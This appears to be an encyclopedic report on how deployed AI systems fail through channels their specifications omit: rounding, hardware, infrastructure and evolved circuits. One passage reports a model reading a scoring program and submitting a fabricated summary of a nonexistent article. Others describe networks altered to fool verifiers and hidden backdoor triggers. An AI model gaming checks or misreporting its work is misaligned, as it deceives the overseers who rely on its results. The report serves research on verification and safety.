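# Failures of deployed AI systems that lie outside their formal specification

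## What a specification covers and what it leaves out

A formal specification states which inputs a system may receive and which outputs it must return, precisely enough for engineers to test or prove that the system complies before people depend on it. For an artificial intelligence (AI) system, the specification usually describes the trained model, but the deployed system also includes the hardware, software, data feeds and staff that connect the model to the world. A chip's number format, a setting stored in a file or an update to a neighbouring machine can change the system's behaviour, and specifications rarely list such things. A system can therefore pass every test derived from its specification and still fail in use, because those tests vary only what the specification lists.

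### Requirements, specifications and domain assumptions

The usual vocabulary for this gap comes from requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that studies what a system has to achieve. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set it out in "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997). By Zave's own account, the paper shows that when it comes to requirements the environment is "the only thing". A course sheet, the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, takes its definitions from that paper. A requirement, R, is a property that the customer wants the world to have because of the machine. A domain assumption, D, describes the world as it is without the machine or in spite of it. A specification, S, also expresses a wish, but one that engineers can implement directly and that supports the requirement. The three belong together in one formula:

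S, D ⊢ R

The turnstile means that R follows logically from S and D together. Neither is enough alone. Authors also commonly use E or K for the domain assumptions, but the relation is the same.

*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) uses a lift to show how a specification, S, combines with facts about the world to meet a requirement, R. Passengers want the car to stop level with the floor they asked for. The control computer cannot directly detect the car's position, but it can switch the motor on and off, set its direction and read a sensor at each floor. Jackson calls such events and states shared phenomena because they belong both to the machine and to the world outside it. Two facts about the equipment connect them to what passengers want: a floor's sensor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inch above it, and a rising car travels another 8 inches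 after the motor stops. S can therefore be as short as "when the sensor comes on, switch off the motor". The car then halts a quarter of an inch below the floor, which satisfies R.

Suppose that wear in the equipment lets the car travel 12 inches instead of 8. The computer still switches off the motor at the right instant and so meets S, but the car stops 3.75 inches too high because D is false. Jackson separates such cases from plain programming errors, which he illustrates with the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine.

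D can also be incomplete, which matters more for this report. Jackson insists that R must be deducible from S and D with no further knowledge of the environment. If the stopping distance also depends on how many people are in the car, and D omits load, then the deduction is incomplete even if the lift happens to work for years. An engineer can find a false assumption by checking it against the equipment, but has nothing to check when the assumption is missing.

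On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm and ran off the end of the runway and over an earth bank. Ladkin's *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams* records that two people died. The section on reliability requirements in Sommerville's *Software Engineering* reports that the computer-controlled brakes did not work for nine seconds after touchdown because the braking system had not registered the landing. A safety feature also held back reverse thrust, because using it in the air is catastrophic. The inquiry found that the braking software had operated according to its specification. That specification could secure a safe stop only if an aircraft on the ground produced the signals that the software treated as evidence of landing, and for those nine seconds this aircraft did not.

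### What serves as a specification for an AI system

The scheme also applies to learned systems, but Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Failure to Alignment* that S is often underspecified for machine learning, because the behaviour is learned from data and nobody wrote it down. They also note that the domain assumptions stay implicit in the choice of that data. In practice, several quite different things serve as S, often in the same product.

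The simplest way to limit what a specification covers is to state an input domain, such as "colour images of this size". The specification then guarantees nothing about inputs outside that domain. *Composing Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1993) made this point long before deep learning. It observes that a digital circuit may behave bizarrely if an input line carries an improper voltage, such as one representing "1/2" where the design allows only 0 or 1. It concludes that a proper specification of an interactive system guarantees a property only under the assumption that the environment satisfies some property of its own.

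A training objective is another candidate. It is the mathematical expression that training increases or decreases, and for many learned systems it is the only precise account of what the designers wanted. Rudner and Toner (2021) distinguish three levels of specification in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, for instance that a robot move a mug without breaking anything. The design specification is the proxy the designer writes, perhaps a reward for keeping some distance from other objects and a penalty for slowness. The revealed specification is what the system does in use. Rudner and Toner use "specification" to mean little more than the objective, which is narrower than Zave and Jackson's S.

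When AI systems write programs, a test suite commonly stands in for the specification S, and the suite can be wrong. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models programming problems in which one test expected an incorrect answer, so any program that passed every test was faulty.

The security equivalent of a specification is a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning partly by the attacker's goal (such as forcing wrong predictions or extracting private data), capabilities (such as control over training data, or permission only to send queries) and knowledge of the system. A defence that works against one combination of these may fail against another.

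An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the manufacturer or regulator allows it to drive itself. In Zave and Jackson's terms this is mostly D, because it describes roads, light and weather, though people often treat it as part of the vehicle's specification. Course slides from Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) describe the interface of a vehicle with learned parts. Lidar, cameras, pressure sensors and GPS send signals in, and commands go out to the engine and brakes. The engineers can only make assumptions about everything beyond that interface.

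Chatbots and agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) usually get their instructions from a system prompt, the standing text that a developer places ahead of the user's words. Park (2026), in *Agentic Problem Frames*, proposes turning this text into a job description that sets out an agent's authority, its working context and the criteria for judging its results. Park also argues that the specification for these systems must be completed at the moment of use rather than at design time, because a request such as "prepare for a business trip" is incomplete until someone supplies company policy and the traveller's circumstances. The support for the proposal is conceptual, consisting of two worked scenarios without measured failure rates, but the problem is real because a prompt in ordinary language is seldom precise enough to test a system against, let alone to prove that the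 system meets it.

### Unspecified channels

Whether a specification can isolate a program from the world is an old dispute. Edsger Dijkstra, one of the founders of the study of program correctness, argued in 1989 that a specification should act as a logical "firewall" between two questions: whether a program that meets it is one that people would like to have, and how to build such a program. Jackson, in *Engineering and Software Engineering*, rejects this idea for systems that act on the physical world. He argues that parts of that world behave like shared variables, through which one piece of software can affect another by a path that appears in neither program. His example is a nuclear power station where staff updated the software on a data-collecting computer, and the control system linked to that computer responded by shutting the reactor down. Jackson calls a clean formal separation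 impossible, but that conclusion is stronger than necessary. A proof that a program meets its specification stays valid whatever surrounds the program, though it doesn't cover routes that the specification omits.

An *unspecified channel* is any path outside the specification by which something affects a system, or by which information enters or leaves it. An *unintended input* is a quantity that changes the output although nobody counted it as an input. *Environmental leakage* is information that reaches a model from its surroundings without its designers intending it, such as a clue to the right answer. *Interactions with infrastructure* are effects of the chips, compilers, routers, networks and operators that run the model and carry its results. They include side channels, in which the way a computation runs, such as its timing or the size of its messages, reveals information that its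 stated output does not contain. Published taxonomies use different categories, though *Omission and commission errors underlying AI failures* (Chanda and Banerjee, 2022) lists unblocked environmental noise and adverse interaction with other technology among its 28 causes.

In an invented example, a hospital uses a model to check chest X-rays for signs of a collapsed lung. The requirement is that a doctor sees every patient with a collapsed lung within an hour. The specification is that the model must return a score between 0 and 1 within ten seconds for any chest X-ray of the agreed size, and must give a score of at least 0.5 to nine in ten of the archived X-rays that show a collapsed lung. The written domain assumptions are that each image belongs to the patient named on the request and that staff call a doctor for every score of 0.5 or more.

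In the hospital's specification, the pixels are the only input. But the program that opens the files also reads a brightness setting stored with each picture, which makes that setting an unintended input. One workstation in the emergency department writes the setting differently, so two files with identical pixels get scores of 0.62 and 0.41, and staff call a doctor for only one of them.

A separate problem is that most of the archive's patients with collapsed lungs were too ill to leave their beds, so staff X-rayed them with a portable machine that prints a small letter in the corner of the image. In training, the model's score came to depend largely on that letter. The model therefore passes the archive test but gives a low score to a patient who walks into the X-ray room with a collapsed lung. This is environmental leakage, and the letter was part of a legitimate input.

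Later the hospital moves the model to a new server whose chips round numbers more coarsely. A score of 0.501 becomes 0.498, so nobody calls the doctor, even though the model itself hasn't changed. The new server also attaches a marked-up image to every positive result. This makes those messages larger, so anyone who can observe the encrypted traffic can tell positive results from negative ones. Both faults are interactions with infrastructure, and the second is also a side channel. The side channel doesn't affect the one-hour requirement, but it violates another requirement, patient privacy, which the hospital never wrote into S.

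In each of these cases the model meets its specification. S describes a function f(x) of the picture x, but the running system computes something more like g(x, e), where e stands for the brightness setting, the chip's rounding and anything else that affects the result. R follows only if D includes the assumption that e stays fixed or makes no difference, and the hospital's D does not include it. For leakage, the missing assumption is that nothing in the picture except the patient's anatomy predicts the diagnosis. The picture x contains both the evidence in the lungs and the letter in the corner, and because the two mostly occur together in the archive, a good score on the archive cannot show which of them the model uses.

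### Three better-known kinds of failure

Much of the research on AI failure concerns problems within the specification or at its stated limits. Specification gaming is the best known of these. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues count an action as gaming if the model's developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on the evaluation function. The fault is in the specification itself, because the objective rewards something other than what people want, and the remedy is a better objective. A channel failure can occur even when the objective is faultless. Rudner and Toner allow for this when they note that a system with a well-specified objective can still fail for unrelated reasons.

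Specification gaming can combine with failures that come from a task's surroundings. Rudner and Toner mention a tic-tac-toe program that evolved to win by making moves that crashed its opponent's software. The objective, to win, was badly stated, and the program met it by means outside the game. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues saw a milder version in a clerical task where the file for one assignment was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from 2025, opened the scoring program, which checked little more than the format of the answers, and then submitted a summary of an article that did not exist. Inventing the summary was gaming, but the model's access to the scoring program was part of the task's surroundings. Gaming is common. Every leading model the researchers tested did it in most of their eight settings, and in four pairs of openly available models, the version with reinforcement learning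 for reasoning did it 32% to 170% more often than its predecessor.

Distribution shift means that a system receives inputs unlike those it learned from. The inputs come through the declared route, and only their values are unusual. Bennaceur and colleagues searched a driving simulator for situations in which an automated braking system failed to brake properly. They found failures with child pedestrians, with people crossing from left to right, and in poor weather. The camera's intended inputs include children in front of it. The researchers distinguish these valid failures from spurious ones, which occur outside the stated operating domain. However, they take a failure in extreme fog as a sign that the domain should have been defined more narrowly.

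Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies them. Research on them generally starts from a stated threat model, as does the formal robustness problem, which is to determine whether any alteration within a given bound can change the output. Failures outside the specification differ in that the threat model doesn't include the route by which they occur, though an attacker may use such a route too. NIST's taxonomy leaves attacks on the platforms that run AI systems to traditional cybersecurity, and it also excludes design and implementation flaws that cause failures without an attacker. Those exclusions are reasonable for a document about attacks on machine learning, but they cover a good part of the hospital's trouble.

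These categories overlap, and breast screening is a borderline case. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output* (2026) examined 498 machines, most of those in the UK screening programme, and found a range of image-processing versions, settings and dose levels. It relied on information stored in image files and did not measure the effect on any AI product. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* (2025) measured such an effect for ultrasound, and found that some diagnostic models performed well after an imaging software update while others generalised poorly. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography system at 12 sites without letting it affect care, they found a distribution shift and had to recalibrate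 the system's threshold.

Suppose a manufacturer updates the processing software on a mammography machine and the AI that reads its images gets worse. Measured at the model, this is distribution shift, since the pixels no longer resemble the training data. But the patients are the same, and the cause is an equipment change that a specification reading "a mammogram" does not cover. If the specification had listed the permitted software versions, the same update would have breached a stated condition. How the failure is classified therefore depends on how much was written down. The chance of finding the cause partly depends on this too. A hospital that records software versions can match the decline to the date of the update, while one that monitors only the model's scores will see them drift and may look for a change in its patients.

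## What theory proves, and about which system

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once, which testing cannot, but it holds only for the object that the specification describes. For a neural network, that object is usually a function on real numbers of unlimited precision. The program that a hospital or carmaker uses rounds its numbers, in an order that depends on the chip and its software. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) points out that current tools check an idealised description of a network, not the program itself. This difference is usually called the implementation gap.

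### The robustness problem

A standard thing to prove about an image classifier is robustness, meaning that no small change to an image changes the network's answer. The network gives every class a score and picks the class with the highest. To state the property, take an image x* and the class that the network picks for it, and subtract each of the other scores from the score of that class. Write f(x; θ) for the list of differences at an image x, where θ stands for the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The network gives x the same answer as x* as long as no difference is negative. The problem is therefore to show that

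for every x with ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε, f(x; θ) ≥ 0

The double bars denote the distance between two images, for example the largest change to any one pixel, and ε is the largest distance allowed. The function f uses exact real arithmetic.

A verifier is a program that tries to settle this question and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". It is sound if the property really holds whenever it returns "true", and complete if it returns "true" whenever the property holds. Soundness alone isn't enough, because a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound but useless. Soundness still matters more for safety, since an unsound verifier can certify a network that fails. Complete verifiers can take impractically long to run on larger networks, so many verifiers give up completeness. They pass a whole range of inputs through the network layer by layer, compute a lower bound on each difference, and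 return "true" if none of these bounds is below zero.

The same tools can prove other properties. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the field's oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. Its inputs are five measurements of the other aircraft's distance, angle and speed. One property is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A proof of this property covers every combination of measurements within the stated ranges, but not the instruments that supply them.

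Even before it runs, the network being verified differs slightly from the one that was trained, because current verifiers read a translation of it in an exchange format called ONNX. ONNX has no formal definition of what its operations mean. Its documentation explains convolution, the basic operation of many image networks, in a single sentence. A network is also usually part of a larger program that turns the real situation into numbers and the network's output into decisions. In the hospital example, the stray brightness setting enters during the conversion to numbers, so a robustness proof about pixels would not have caught it.

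### The deployed network

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a limited count of significant digits and an exponent. In double precision, the 64-bit format, no number exists between 2^53 and 2^53 + 2, so the computer has to round 2^53 + 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show the consequence with a three-term sum. If the machine rounds towards minus infinity, then

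2^53 + 1 − 2^53 = 0

2^53 − 2^53 + 1 = 1

In real arithmetic, (2^53 + 1) − 2^53 and (2^53 − 2^53) + 1 both equal 1. In double precision, a machine that adds the 1 first gets 0, because 2^53 + 1 rounds to 2^53, while a machine that subtracts the large numbers first gets 1. The result also depends on the number format, so 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0 in single precision (32 bits) and 1 in double precision.

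A neural network's computation consists largely of long sums. Its mathematical description doesn't specify the order of addition because the order makes no difference in real arithmetic. Chips split each sum into pieces and compute them in parallel. The order in which they combine the pieces depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs in the queue, and it can vary between runs on the same machine. *TAO* (2025), a proposal for checking neural network results without trusting the hardware that produced them, also attributes variation to software that merges several operations into one and to schedulers that assign the work differently each time.

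Szász and colleagues therefore write the deployed network as r(x; θ, E). E corresponds to the e of the hospital example and covers number format, rounding rule, hardware, software optimisations, order of operations and any randomness in these. If the order can vary, r(x; θ, E) is a set that contains every output with a probability above zero. The deployed problem is to show that

for every x that the machine can represent with ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε, and for every z in r(x; θ, E), z ≥ 0

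This version ranges over possible outcomes as well as possible inputs, and the statement to prove includes E, which would otherwise be an unwritten domain assumption. Neither version implies the other. For example, a slightly negative difference can round to zero, so a network can satisfy the deployed property but fail the theoretical one.

A verifier is theoretically sound if its "true" is reliable for f, and practically sound if it is reliable for r. Szász and colleagues use interval arithmetic, the basis of many verifiers, to examine whether theoretical soundness implies practical soundness. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, and after each step it rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up. Their Proposition 6.1 shows that the verifier's interval for a sum contains the exact real result, whatever order the verifier adds in. It also shows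 that if the verifier happens to use the order that gives the lowest floating-point result, its lower bound is at or below that result, and if it uses the order that gives the highest, its upper bound is at or above that result. A verifier is therefore practically sound for a machine that always adds in one known order, if the verifier uses the same order.

Proposition 6.2 shows that for any environment that allows every order of addition, there is some order and some input for which the verifier's interval misses a value that the machine can produce. The proof uses only the numbers 1, 1 and 2^53. A verifier that adds the two 1s first makes no rounding error, so its interval is the single point 2^53 + 2, which is the exact sum. A machine that starts with 2^53 and rounds to the nearest number after each addition rounds away each 1 in turn and ends with 2^53, which is outside that interval.

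Verifying in exact arithmetic would not help, because the result would still be about f. A simple rule such as adding the largest numbers first would not help either, because Szász and colleagues show that it does not always give the lowest result. They suspect, but have not proved, that finding the order that gives an extreme result is NP-hard, which would make an efficient general method unlikely to exist.

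### Altered and ordinary networks

To test real verifiers, Szász and colleagues made altered versions of a network that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Each version was meant to work normally in some environments and misclassify almost everything in others. One classified 98.11% of the test images correctly at one numerical precision and 0.11% at another.

Other versions responded to the order of operations. The team ran these in eight environments, combining two software libraries, an ordinary processor or a graphics card, and batches of one image or ten. One version failed in five environments, another in one, and a third in none. With the PyTorch library on the graphics card, changing only the batch size from one image to ten raised one network's score from 0.11% to 98.11%, so the batch size was an unintended input.

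The team then ran ten verifier configurations on the altered networks, with 100 test images for each. The complete verifiers had certified 97 of the 100 images for the original network. For the altered networks they should have certified none, because in the wrong environment each network could fail on any image. All ten detected the easiest order-dependent network, and four detected a harder one, which the researchers attributed to luck. But all ten missed the precision-dependent network and the hardest order-dependent one, typically certifying 94 to 97 images, so none was practically sound.

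The failure on precision is stronger evidence, because the team saw that network collapse in an ordinary number format. The hardest order-dependent network misbehaved in none of the eight environments. The argument for counting it against the verifiers is that nobody can list every order a complex environment might use, so a verifier has to allow for all of them.

In all these cases, someone planted the behaviour deliberately. The researchers say that their alterations would be easy to spot and that their motive was theoretical, and they offer no practically sound verifier. Their experiment shows how far a deployed network can depart from what was proved about it, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary networks do so.

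In earlier work, *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard tested ordinary networks. They trained them on MNIST and on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, and did not alter the weights afterwards. They verified the networks with MIPVerify, a complete verifier, and ran them with five ways of computing convolutions in PyTorch. In 82 of 320 cases, they found an image that the running network misclassified even though the verifier had ruled out any such image. The fastest and least accurate method accounted for 32 of the 82. The cases were extreme, however, because the images lay at the very edge of what the verifier would certify.

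Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined how much this matters for images not chosen to cause the failure. The certifier he tested computes in exact fractions, and its code has a formal proof. It uses the Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the winning class's lead can shrink for each unit of change in the image. The certifier accepts an image for changes of up to ε if the lead is greater than L × ε. Murray found false certificates even though L is an overestimate, which leaves some slack for rounding errors. In unaltered networks, however, he found them only for changes of about two millionths or less. An extensive search of three ordinary networks found none at the usual values of ε, between 0.141 and 0.3.

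When Murray altered the weights, however, some certificates were false. The altered MNIST network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, against 98.40% before, and the certifier accepted 9,549 of 10,000 images. For 24 of those, the running network gave a different answer to another image within the certified distance. There were 204 false certificates (2.5%) for a network that recognises clothing and 370 (7.9%) for one trained on CIFAR-10. A real-arithmetic certifier cannot distinguish the altered networks from the ordinary ones, because they differ only in the size of their rounding errors. Certificates for ordinary networks like these therefore appear reliable in practice at the usual distances, but that is because their rounding errors are small, which the proof does not check. A mismatch between number formats has also degraded the output of a commercial language model, without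 any attacker being involved.

### Putting the arithmetic into the proof

Jia and Rinard reject the idea of leaving a safety margin, for example by verifying a network for ε = 0.1 and promising only 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that the rounding error is smaller than the margin. Murray instead proves how large the error can be. His certifier accepts an image only if the lead exceeds L × ε plus a bound on how far rounding can move the scores anywhere within distance ε of the image.

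The size of the drop in certified accuracy depends on the task. In single precision, the share of MNIST images both correctly classified and certified fell from 95.40% to 95.31%, with measurements taken before deployment to tighten the bound. For CIFAR-10 it fell from 35.95% to 27.52%. The certifier accepts nothing for the altered networks or for 16-bit numbers. It is sound only for standard floating-point rules, and Murray leaves merged operations and code for particular chips to future work. A computer has checked the theorems, but a separate, unproven Python program produced the certificates, so a smaller implementation gap remains inside the certifier.

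Szász and colleagues think practical soundness will require strong assumptions about the environment. If the machine always performs the same operations in the same order, and the verifier follows that order, precision and rounding rule, the proof applies to the machine's actual computation. According to *TAO*, systems that remove randomness from the computation run slower and take more engineering effort. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point and so allows a firm limit on rounding error. Jia and Rinard similarly suggest restricting weights and intermediate results to a coarse grid, so that small errors disappear when the machine rounds to the nearest grid point.

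Another approach is to prove properties of the program itself. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes the few studies that write the network as a program, usually in C, and apply software verification tools to it. Murray reports that these tools still work only for small networks, and that the largest network in the available benchmark has about 170,000 parameters. All of these methods make explicit some part of E that was previously an unstated assumption. Jia and Rinard ask that even sound verifiers come with a statement of which implementations their results apply to.

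### Verified programs in unverified surroundings

Proofs about conventional software, by comparison, do concern the code of a running program. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each stores copies of data on several computers and has to keep them consistent when machines crash or messages are lost. The team found 16 bugs through code review and testing. Eleven were in or around the shim layer, the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified program to the operating system and the network. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications.

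Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its shim layer sent messages over UDP, which can lose or duplicate them. A duplicate message could overwrite a newer value with an old one, so a user might see a reply but not the request it answered. The developers replied that the system is consistent if the communication properties stated in its model hold. This is true of the proof, but UDP does not guarantee those properties.

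Some of the other bugs came from resources and tools that the proofs did not cover. One function in Verdi ran out of stack memory and crashed its server when a recovering machine had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. Verdi's developers had generated the code from a verified original, but the proof did not cover memory. When the theorem prover crashed, a fault in IronFleet's build tool made it report success for any program, even one that asserted a falsehood.

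Fonseca and colleagues found no mistakes in the verified protocols, the rules by which the machines reach agreement, in more than eight months of searching. Protocols are notoriously hard to get right, and 12 of 555 bug reports from one year in four widely used unverified systems concerned the protocol. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing total counts, because the unverified systems are much larger and do far more. Even so, the proofs seem to have removed a kind of error that mature products still have.

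The faults were in the interface parts, which usually came to a few hundred lines of code. A toolkit that mainly tests those parts, partly by duplicating messages and interrupting disk writes, detects 13 of the 16 bugs. The study does not show that the rest of the surroundings were sound, because it excluded operating system and hardware faults. It also covered only three prototypes.

### Agents inside the world

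A verified server or classifier has a recognisable boundary where data enters and leaves. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) question whether an agent that acts in the physical world has such a boundary. Their first example is Alexei, who plays a video game that he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. The game is a function from button presses to pixels, and Alexei can hold all of it in mind. Emmy, by contrast, is part of the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same material.

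Theories of rational action mostly describe Alexei. The standard example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. At each step, AIXI outputs an action and receives an observation and a reward. It considers every program that could be producing these observations and rewards, and weights each program q by 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. Only actions, observations and rewards pass between AIXI and its environment, so the model leaves out heat, timing, power supply and damage to the agent's own memory.

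An embedded agent, in Demski and Garrabrant's sense, has no well-defined input and output channels. One reason is that a large enough world may contain copies of the agent. If two robots run the same program and have had the same experiences, they will make the same decision. Whether that decision controls one body or two then depends on where we draw the boundary around the agent.

Treating the agent as part of the world also disrupts the usual way of comparing actions by their expected value. Suppose an agent can take a $5 or a $10 note and knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the $5. The probability that it takes the $10 is then zero, so the usual formula for the expected value of taking the $10 divides zero by zero. Alexei avoids this problem because his own choice is not among the facts he reasons about.

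Size also causes a problem for theorems about learning, which often assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers. One useful bound doesn't need this assumption. If a hypothesis has prior probability π, the agent's total prediction loss exceeds that hypothesis's loss by at most log(1/π), so a prior of 1/1,024 adds at most 10 bits of loss. But the bound only compares the agent with its hypotheses, which may all be wrong. If they are, the agent's beliefs can oscillate forever, its probabilities can be unreliable, and it can misjudge what causes what. The known proofs that AIXI chooses good actions, as opposed to making good predictions, all assume realizability.

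An agent inside the world cannot hold a complete model of it, because the model would have to contain the agent and therefore the model itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives a precise example. AIXI considers only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and AIXI itself cannot be approximated this way. If two AIXI agents meet, each therefore faces an environment it does not consider, so results that assume realizability (that the true environment is among those considered) do not apply to either.

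Demski and Garrabrant accept that a theory may idealise, but object that AIXI's idealisation removes the features they want to understand. Their objection is not about how slow AIXI would be to run. The argument is conceptual and does not establish that any particular product has a harmful unspecified channel. Fixed inputs and outputs describe a lift controller well enough for most purposes, even though it is also part of the physical world. Assuming fixed inputs and outputs is harder to justify for an agent that can run programs, change files and affect the machine it runs on.

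### Guaranteed safe AI

One response to proofs that cover only the program is to include the program's surroundings in the proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes this for powerful AI systems. The approach has three parts: a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or puts an upper bound on the probability that it does not.

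They first argue that testers can miss a serious fault and that an attacker may be better at finding it. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. An attacker can also plant behaviour that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing its trigger. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the situation with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later helped bring the rate below 0.4% per decade.

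The definition of guaranteed safe AI requires the world model to cover all future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification, so the model must not omit any channel through which harm could occur. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by the assurance they would give. The lowest rank is having no world model, followed by opaque learned simulators, expert-checked causal models, and models with a proven link to the laws of physics. At the top are specifications that hold in every possible world and so need no model. They concede that even a perfect model of physics would not settle whether a molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

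Critics reply that the world model is itself an assumption. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues that the proposal only moves the problem, since someone must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the effort listing what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the guarantee for the Perseverance Mars lander covered only the internal design of its software, not the landing or even a short circuit in the computer.

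Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even small language models are far too large to verify, and that conclusions that treat floating-point numbers as real numbers are irrelevant. The objection about size has weakened. Murray notes that Lipschitz-based certification can now be applied to networks with billions of parameters, though it proves only robustness. He also developed his own machine-checked proofs with the help of Claude Code and ChatGPT. His false certificates support the objection about arithmetic, but his repair shows that the problem does not rule out verifying networks of modest size.

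Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the complaint about world models and reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model's probability of being wrong is at most p at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.001 and n = 1,000 that is only about 37%, so a useful guarantee needs either a very reliable model or few steps. They also argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would need an accurate picture of the world, so accurate models must be possible. They add that every approach to safety rests on beliefs about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit.

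*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence by a co-author of the proposal, concedes that the guarantees concern a model but replies that a model can be imprecise and still true. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees supports a valid proof as long as the temperature does stay below 50. The defence also proposes monitoring the system during operation and switching to a more cautious backup if observations depart from the model.

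These replies work well for quantities that somebody has thought to include, but they help less when the model omits a channel entirely. Nobody can estimate p for an influence that nobody has considered, and an omitted heater can push the temperature above 50 however loose the prediction looked. The thermometer would reveal the heater's effect, but monitoring would not reveal that the hospital's encrypted messages give away diagnoses by their size unless somebody had thought to monitor message sizes. Hatfield-Dodds's list of possible dangers can also omit such a channel. A test of the deployed system exercises the real arithmetic, network and memory whether or not anyone has listed them, but it covers only the inputs and conditions that the testers try, and it exposes a fault only if they measure the right thing.

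## Experiments in which optimisation used an unmodelled channel

A search algorithm tests thousands of candidate designs and keeps the ones that score best. It selects on score alone, so a design that benefits from an unmodelled property of the chip, the simulator or the test procedure survives just as an intended solution would. In a controlled experiment, researchers can then examine the winning design to find out what it depends on. This is easiest with electronic circuits, because researchers can cut connections, warm the chip or unplug nearby equipment.

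### Circuits evolved on real hardware

An evolutionary algorithm starts from random designs, scores each one, and forms the next generation by recombining and slightly altering the best. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson used such an algorithm to configure a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip of small logic cells whose functions and connections software can set. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It could use a 10 × 10 corner of the chip's 64 × 64 cells, and had no clock or outside components to time the input. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while the tones repeat every 1 or 0.1 milliseconds, and many people thought the task impossible.

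Every trial ran on the physical chip rather than in simulation. A PC loaded each of the 50 designs in a generation, played ten half-second tones in random order, and scored the difference between the average output voltages for the two frequencies. At first, the instrument that averaged the voltage responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, so a circuit that just copied its input to its output earned a score. The search got stuck on such circuits until Thompson calibrated the instrument to remove the difference. After about 4,100 generations, the output switched cleanly between the two voltages. The run lasted 5,000 generations and took two to three weeks.

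Only about half of the circuit had a wired path to the output. To find which cells the circuit needed, Thompson used a program that fixed cells at constant values, one after another, and kept each change that did no harm. This left 32 cells that could not be fixed without making the circuit worse. Some of them had no wired path to the output. Fixing one of these degraded the circuit severely, although no other cell used its result. Thompson suggested that the cells without a wired path affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which. In a purely digital description of the chip, these cells cannot affect the output, so a proof based on that description would have treated them as irrelevant.

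Temperature was another unintended input. During evolution the chip's case stayed within about 5°C of 31.2°C, and the finished circuit worked perfectly across that range. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, the output began to drop out briefly during the 10 kHz tone. When the chip cooled to 23.5°C on a cool evening with the laboratory windows open, brief pulses appeared during the 1 kHz tone. The winning design's score also fell by about 7% when it was moved to a different region of the same chip. But another design from the final population scored within 0.1% of perfect in the new position, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

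Later researchers got similar results with current chips. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* repeats the tone experiment successfully. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, evolved an oscillator and copied it to three other chips of the same model. Two produced no output and the third ran at a different frequency. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output stopped, and normal behaviour returned when the chip cooled. The evolved design was fragile, since it was unsteady even on its own chip. But a simple hand-designed oscillator also varied, from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, across four supposedly identical chips.

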